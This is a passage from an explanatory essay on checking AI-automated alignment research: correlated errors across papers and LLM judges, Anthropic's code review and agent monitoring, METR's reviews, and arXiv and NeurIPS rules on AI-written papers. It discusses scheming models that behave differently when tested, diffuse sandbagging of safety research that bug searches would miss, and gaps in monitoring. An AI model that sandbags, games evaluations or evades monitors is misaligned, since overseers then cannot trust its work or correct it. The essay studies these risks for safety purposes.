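Together, the ten papers provide only slightly more evidence than two independent ones. Even another hundred papers of the same kind would leave the risk at about 2.4%. A company that treated the original ten as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 6,000, even though each paper reported its result correctly.

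Testing the assumption would help much more than adding papers. If researchers could reduce the chance that it was wrong from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 0.25%. Dividing the papers between two unrelated assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, would reduce the risk nearly as much, to 0.27%.

The example may be too optimistic because it treats the assumption as equally likely to fail for safe and scheming models. If the assumption is that models behave the same in tests as in use, a scheming model has a reason to violate it. If the assumption had a 50% chance of failing for a scheming model, the risk after ten papers would still be 11%.

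In practice, people may not have noticed the shared assumption, let alone estimated how likely it is to be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering. These are diagrams that show which pieces of evidence depend on one another, but someone still has to identify the dependencies. A company could instead have an agent select a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but the company would then have to trust the agent's choice.

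### Human research has these faults too

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also share assumptions and misjudge evidence. About half the social science papers in SCORE's replications, all written by humans, failed the usual test. If automated research only has to be as reliable as the research it replaces, the existence of correlated errors isn't a decisive objection.

But people also judge human research by how it came about. Carlsmith points out that a scientist often has good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work rather than to please a reviewer. This evidence may be harder to get about an AI agent, so reviewers have to rely more on the paper itself. Human scientists also work in separate groups, which make different mistakes and criticise one another. If copies of a few models do most of the research in a field, much of that criticism may disappear.

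A company could respond by trusting AI-written papers less. This would protect it from some errors, but wouldn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. Suppose the company gives each of the ten papers a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3 and still treats them as independent. It would estimate the risk at 0.4%, well below the 2.4% that follows from the shared assumption. If the papers were in fact independent, this discount would discard most of their evidence. The company needs to know how the papers depend on one another as well as how reliable each one is.

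### Starting with what can be measured

Another reply is that AI agents can begin with problems where progress is measurable. Anthropic chose its ten alignment failures partly for this reason, and contrasts them with harder problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike argues that researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment. Researchers could also ask models to repeat the most interesting results many times. Leike thinks people only need to build an AI researcher that they trust and that is as good as they are, and that they will be able to understand its work because alignment research is their own field.

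Carlsmith proposes a similar order. Agents would first automate research that experiments or formal methods can check. They would then use the results to improve methods for evaluating conceptual work, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it.

Measurable work has already produced useful results, and it can also test a shared assumption directly. Leike reports that Anthropic found training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware that it was being tested. After Anthropic removed the data, the model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. This is evidence against the worry that the model's good scores came mainly from recognising tests. It is weaker evidence about future models that are better at hiding such awareness.

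Even a repeatable measurement can be misinterpreted, however. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives an example from neuroscience. Published figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals range from about 1 to about 10 milliseconds. The commenter thinks one of the experiments instead measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between two cells. Repeating either experiment would give the same number, so Leike's suggestion of many repetitions would not reveal such a mistake.

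Carlsmith replied that once someone proposes this explanation, further experiments can test it. The commenter answered that people can verify a flaw that an AI system points out, but not its claim that nothing is missing. This is a serious problem for safety assessments, which depend on considering all the important ways they could be wrong. Carlsmith agrees that combining varied evidence into a risk estimate is partly conceptual work, but thinks people may not need much help from AI to do it for a human-level researcher. Starting with measurable failures therefore makes the individual results more reliable and leaves the final judgement to people, which is reasonable as long as they can still understand the evidence.

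### Using different models and methods

If copies of one model share mistakes, a laboratory could use models from several companies. One participant in the discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* proposes a diverse group of AI researchers that would fail in slightly different ways and notice one another's failures.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this idea on LLM judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked the judges which of two answers was better and measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. The formula for correlated forecasters also gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as the correlated ones. The table shows the results for 400 pairs of answers.

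| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five open models and six leading models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three leading models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors by a leading model and a small open model were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.07. But adding the small models to the panel didn't produce the best vote on the first set of questions, because the small models were wrong about a third of the time. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

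If two checks each catch 60% of the false claims among the 1,000, and their misses have a 0.56 correlation, about 13.5% of the claims that pass both are false. With a correlation of 0.07, the share is 8.6%, close to the 7.8% for independent checks. Using different checkers can therefore help a lot, but only if the second is different enough from the first and still catches many errors by itself.

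Using judge models from different companies has had mixed effects. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families were equivalent to about two independent ones, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

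A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. The correlations for leading models could be too high, however, because some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. When a key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is counted as mistaken, and such cases make up a larger share of a very accurate model's errors.

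Using a different kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with systems built specifically to make decisions, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such system. All these studies used narrow tasks with reference answers. Agents doing open-ended research have more ways to be wrong, so they may agree on a particular wrong result less often. They could still share the assumption behind their results.

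Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. This would work for checking citations or calculations, where people can establish the right answers. For scheming, researchers would need models they knew were scheming. They can deliberately train a model to misbehave, but they would then have to judge whether it resembles one that began scheming by itself, which is the kind of judgement they were trying to check.

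### Training agents to judge better

The last reply is that better training could make agents reliable at fuzzy tasks. Human approval alone is a poor signal for that training. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that rewarding research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues see two main alternatives to approval alone.

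One approach is to train agents on related tasks with known answers and hope that the skill generalises. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design a new experiment to test whether a model is honest. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing. Researchers also can't measure how well the skill generalises unless they can already evaluate the new experiment.

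The other is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise work they couldn't evaluate alone. For example, two agents might debate a claim until a person has to judge only one disputed step. This suits a deductive argument, where the conclusion follows if every step is correct. In a safety assessment, each step produces a probability, and the person can't combine these without knowing how they depend on one another. Some steps also remain matters of judgement, such as how far results from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to the next model.

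Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. Carlsmith is more hopeful because automated researchers could run many experiments on oversight methods, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

Researchers can test some of these methods on questions that have known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise work that experts can grade, or giving agents the records of a finished project that is too recent to be in their training data. They also propose planting errors across a collection of papers and measuring how many a second team finds with AI help. That experiment would resemble a safety assessment more closely than planting errors in single papers, especially if some of the errors were assumptions that several papers shared.

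## Checks now in use at laboratories, archives and conferences

Laboratories, archives and conferences already receive more AI-written work than people can read closely, so they have had to choose checks before anyone knows which are most effective. Most are quick checks of code, text or references, and few involve repeating an experiment.

### Code review at Anthropic

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains with two colleagues what happens to each proposed change:

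1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change with no memory of how the first one wrote it.
2. Automated tests run on several platforms, and any failure blocks the change.
3. A group of agents looks for bugs, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether nobody, one person or two people must approve.
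5. After the tests run again, Anthropic's staff use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch it off.

The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author. But *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a programmer's commentary on the process (paddo, 2026), reports that changes to sensitive parts such as billing always need a person, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

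From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. Users could still have met slightly more faults than before. For example, if the team reversed 5% of 1,000 changes in June and 3% of 2,000 in September, reversals would have risen from 50 to 60. The lower rate also can't be credited to the review process alone, because the models that wrote the code may have improved over the same months.

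A reversal happens only when someone notices a problem. Customers complain about a broken billing page, but an experiment with a leaked test set runs without errors and produces a better score. A low reversal rate is therefore much weaker evidence of correctness in research code than in a product.

Anthropic also tests the reviewer. According to paddo, the team turns each past incident into a test case and drops any change to the reviewer's instructions or model that doesn't raise its score. This resembles a planted-error test with real errors, though it covers only errors that somebody eventually found. After agents argued over one change through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, the team made the reviewer stop after three rounds and ask the author to rethink.

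Code review is normally also meant to teach people how the program works. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head. That may be acceptable for a product that engineers can quickly roll back, but it would be more worrying in alignment research, where people need to understand the evidence to judge whether a model is safe.

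All the AI reviewers in this process are versions of Claude. paddo looked at 51 cases in which a model from another company reviewed a change after Claude had. The second model found at least one real bug in 45 cases and a serious one in 29. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong.

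These figures are rough because the serious bugs came from only about ten changes, some of the code was written after Claude's review, and Claude decided which findings were real. A second review by Claude might also have found some of the bugs. But in a separate test, Claude Opus failed the same two checks in all four attempts at one change, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. This fits the research on LLM judges, which found that models often share mistakes and that the right second model can catch some of them.

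### Monitoring and outside review

Reviewing finished code doesn't show what else an agent did while writing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors agents that its staff use. AI monitors read some of the agents' records, and a second stage of filtering follows. The filters are supposed to select the most suspicious records, and about 50 a week go to human researchers. In September, engineers and agents made more than 30,000 changes a day to Anthropic's main code repository, so people see only a tiny part of the agents' work.

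The monitors don't cover all the agents' work, and Anthropic details some weaknesses only in an unredacted version of the report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) lists problems that the report discloses, including a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

One danger Anthropic assesses is "diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant R&D", in which a model does many pieces of safety research slightly worse than it could. A search for bugs would probably miss this, because each experiment could run correctly and still be a poor choice.

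Outsiders can inspect some of the evidence on terms that Anthropic sets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

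METR had better access for the other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive private data as well as the internal report. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

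A reader with only the public report would have had little basis for choosing between these views. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers an earlier report from February, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability.

Other companies have admitted outside reviewers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies would start operating without authorisation, not whether the agents' research is correct.

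### arXiv's bans and limits

arXiv, the largest site for papers that have not yet been through peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to turn away poor submissions. It received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The latest batch produced almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers. Gault (2026), a reporter at the news site 404 Media, describes four changes to arXiv's rules in about a year.

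| Date | New rule |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Computer scientists can post review articles and position papers only after peer review |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an existing author; a university email address is no longer enough |
| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Each person can submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once |

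arXiv's ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check what a language model wrote. 404 Media gives examples from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section. They include references to papers that don't exist and a chatbot's leftover reminder to replace illustrative data with real numbers. Dietterich argues that after such a mistake, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

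Such a strict standard should raise few false alarms, but it may also catch few violations. An author can delete the chatbot's remarks and look up the references without checking any results. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection program and readers' complaints, according to CERN Courier (2026). arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says that such tools are useful only for a short time because AI systems change and authors adapt. A specialist quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubts that arXiv's staff can enforce the policy on so many papers.

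Banned authors may have to get their next papers through peer review before arXiv will accept them. CERN Courier reports that arXiv typically lifts this condition after three papers. The condition shifts the work of checking these papers from arXiv's moderators to reviewers at journals and conferences, who are also mostly unpaid.

The October limit is meant to reduce the number of submissions. Dietterich says that a fairly small group of authors submits many poor papers and takes up much of the moderators' time. But the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an academic blogger, expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the number of volunteers. Rejected papers also count towards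 the limit, so a careful researcher who works quickly with AI faces the same limit as a careless one.

arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports. This is 4% more than in September, though October was a day longer. One month can't show whether submissions would have grown faster without the limit. It does show that the limit didn't bring the total down at once.

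For about three months from November 2025, SocArXiv, a smaller archive for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI to relieve its moderators and write a policy, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

### Detecting AI-written text at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting an experiment. In 2026 the track's organisers required authors to write these papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. Authors had to declare how they had used AI, and reviewers had to promise not to write their reviews with it.

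NeurIPS (2026) reports that the organisers enforced the rule on authors with Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a paper into passages and estimates the probability that each contains AI-written text. Pangram flags passages above 75%, and a paper's score is the percentage of its passages that are flagged. A paper with 40 of its 50 passages flagged scores 80%.

When the AI-text detector Pangram used its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 273 of 969 papers (28%) scored 100%. One AI-written paragraph could make it flag a whole passage, so the organisers switched to passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% then fell from 43% to 13%. The organisers combined the new scores with other evidence.

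| Score | Other evidence | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, or had another paper rejected under the rule | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The authors denied using AI or didn't declare it | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejected unless the authors could show that they had complied |

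Altogether, the organisers rejected 178 papers (18%) without review and asked the authors of another 123 (13%) for proof.

The organisers tested the detector before relying on it. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT's release, scored 50% or more, but that result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.9%. Earlier audits had found a rate below 0.1%, which would mean about one wrongly flagged paper among 969. The detector also missed some AI text. With 100-word passages, only seven of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored at least 90%, though all ten scored at least 70%. The detector never flagged a text when AI had completed 20% or less of it.

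Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the text. It would miss an experiment with a leaked test set if a person wrote it up, and it would flag a sound experiment that a model described accurately. The organisers' main argument is that when authors submit text that a model wrote, reviewers can't tell whether the authors verified it and have to do so themselves.

To prove compliance, authors had to supply an online version of the paper with its editing history and identify one version from before they used AI and another from just after the AI's largest edits. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The organisers expect such records to become standard. Conferences could ask for a similar history of experiments, and the signing tools that software developers use would make it harder to fake one afterwards.

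### Invented references in published papers

References provide the best evidence of what gets past existing checks, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023. A program compared each reference with the database entry for the identifier printed beside it. A language model set aside likely formatting errors. The program then searched four databases for the remaining titles and counted a reference as invented if its title appeared in none of them.

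| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The audit also counted the invented references, which rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Only about 36 papers per 10,000 (one in 277) contained any, so some must have contained more than one. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) places the sharpest rise in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. Review articles had the highest rate, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

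The true numbers are probably higher, because the program skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. Most of those were websites, books and similar sources, but an invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the program could catch one only if the reference carried an identifier belonging to something else. Topaz and colleagues didn't measure how many invented references the program missed. When three reviewers examined 500 results without seeing the program's verdicts, they found that 91% of the references it had called invented really were.

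In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) used a program to check every reference in the proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences, then searched by hand for any it couldn't find. They found no untraceable references in papers from 2021, but in 2025 every conference had some, in 2% to 6% of its papers. In one paper, more than half the references were untraceable. Each conference published only about 50 to 100 papers, so only a handful at each were affected, but all of these had passed peer review.

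Disclosure rules didn't help. All four conferences required authors to declare their use of AI, but none declared using it for references. In one paper, a link ended with a tag that ChatGPT adds to web addresses, though the authors had declared using AI only for grammar. Bienz and colleagues can't prove that AI invented the references, but they know of no other explanation for the increase.

Scans of papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference found at least 50 with an invented reference that reviewers hadn't flagged.

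Another untraceable reference led to an unfinished paper with empty figures on ResearchGate, where anyone can upload work. Someone had posted it on the day of the conference's submission deadline, and the same account later added 40 similar papers. A program that accepted any matching title on the web would have passed this reference.

Invented references may soon become a poor warning sign. Bienz and colleagues could not get a newer version of ChatGPT to invent a complete reference, although the model still got authors and identifiers wrong. An AI agent can also look up its references before submitting, as ScientistOne does. A reference list without errors would then no longer suggest that anyone had checked the rest of the paper.

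### What the checks target

| Check | Error it targets | What can still get through | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code review | Bugs and security faults | Bugs that Claude overlooks; badly designed experiments | AI agents and some staff |
| METR's reviews | Safety conclusions that the evidence doesn't support | Errors in evidence that METR can't see | METR and company staff |
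| arXiv's ban | Unchecked AI output | False results in tidy papers | Moderators and readers |
| arXiv's monthly limit | Too many papers | Any kind of error | Moderators |
| NeurIPS's text detector | AI-written prose | Any error by a human writer | Organisers, and authors who appeal |
| Reference audits | Sources that don't exist | Real sources that don't support the claim | Outside researchers |

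Only Anthropic's check includes running the code, and its tests show whether a program behaves as expected, not whether a scientific claim is true. METR's reviews come closest to assessing what the evidence means, but they cover one company's conclusions about risk, not the thousands of smaller results that the company's agents produce. None of the archive or conference rules would catch a number copied from the wrong run, an error that auditors often found in AI-written papers.

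### Who pays

Authors benefit from each extra publication, while moderators and reviewers do most of the checking without pay. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) mentions a researcher who took 54 seconds to create a fake paper about an experiment that never took place. A moderator who spent ten minutes checking it would work about 11 times as long as the researcher did.

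Anthropic pays for its own code review and benefits from faster development, so it has a reason to find the cheapest process that keeps faults rare. This incentive works well when faults soon cost the company money. It is weaker for safety research, because a wrong conclusion may let the company release a model sooner, while people outside the company bear much of the harm.

At NeurIPS, authors who used AI heavily had to assemble evidence that they had checked its work. This moves some of the work of checking to the people who save time by using AI, and it is much easier for authors who kept good records from the start. But someone still has to read the evidence, and reading 123 editing histories would take the organisers a long time.

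Repeating experiments takes more resources than any of these checks. At the ICML reproductions event, volunteers and their agents did much of that work, but only after the conference had accepted the papers, so a failed reproduction couldn't lead to a paper's rejection.
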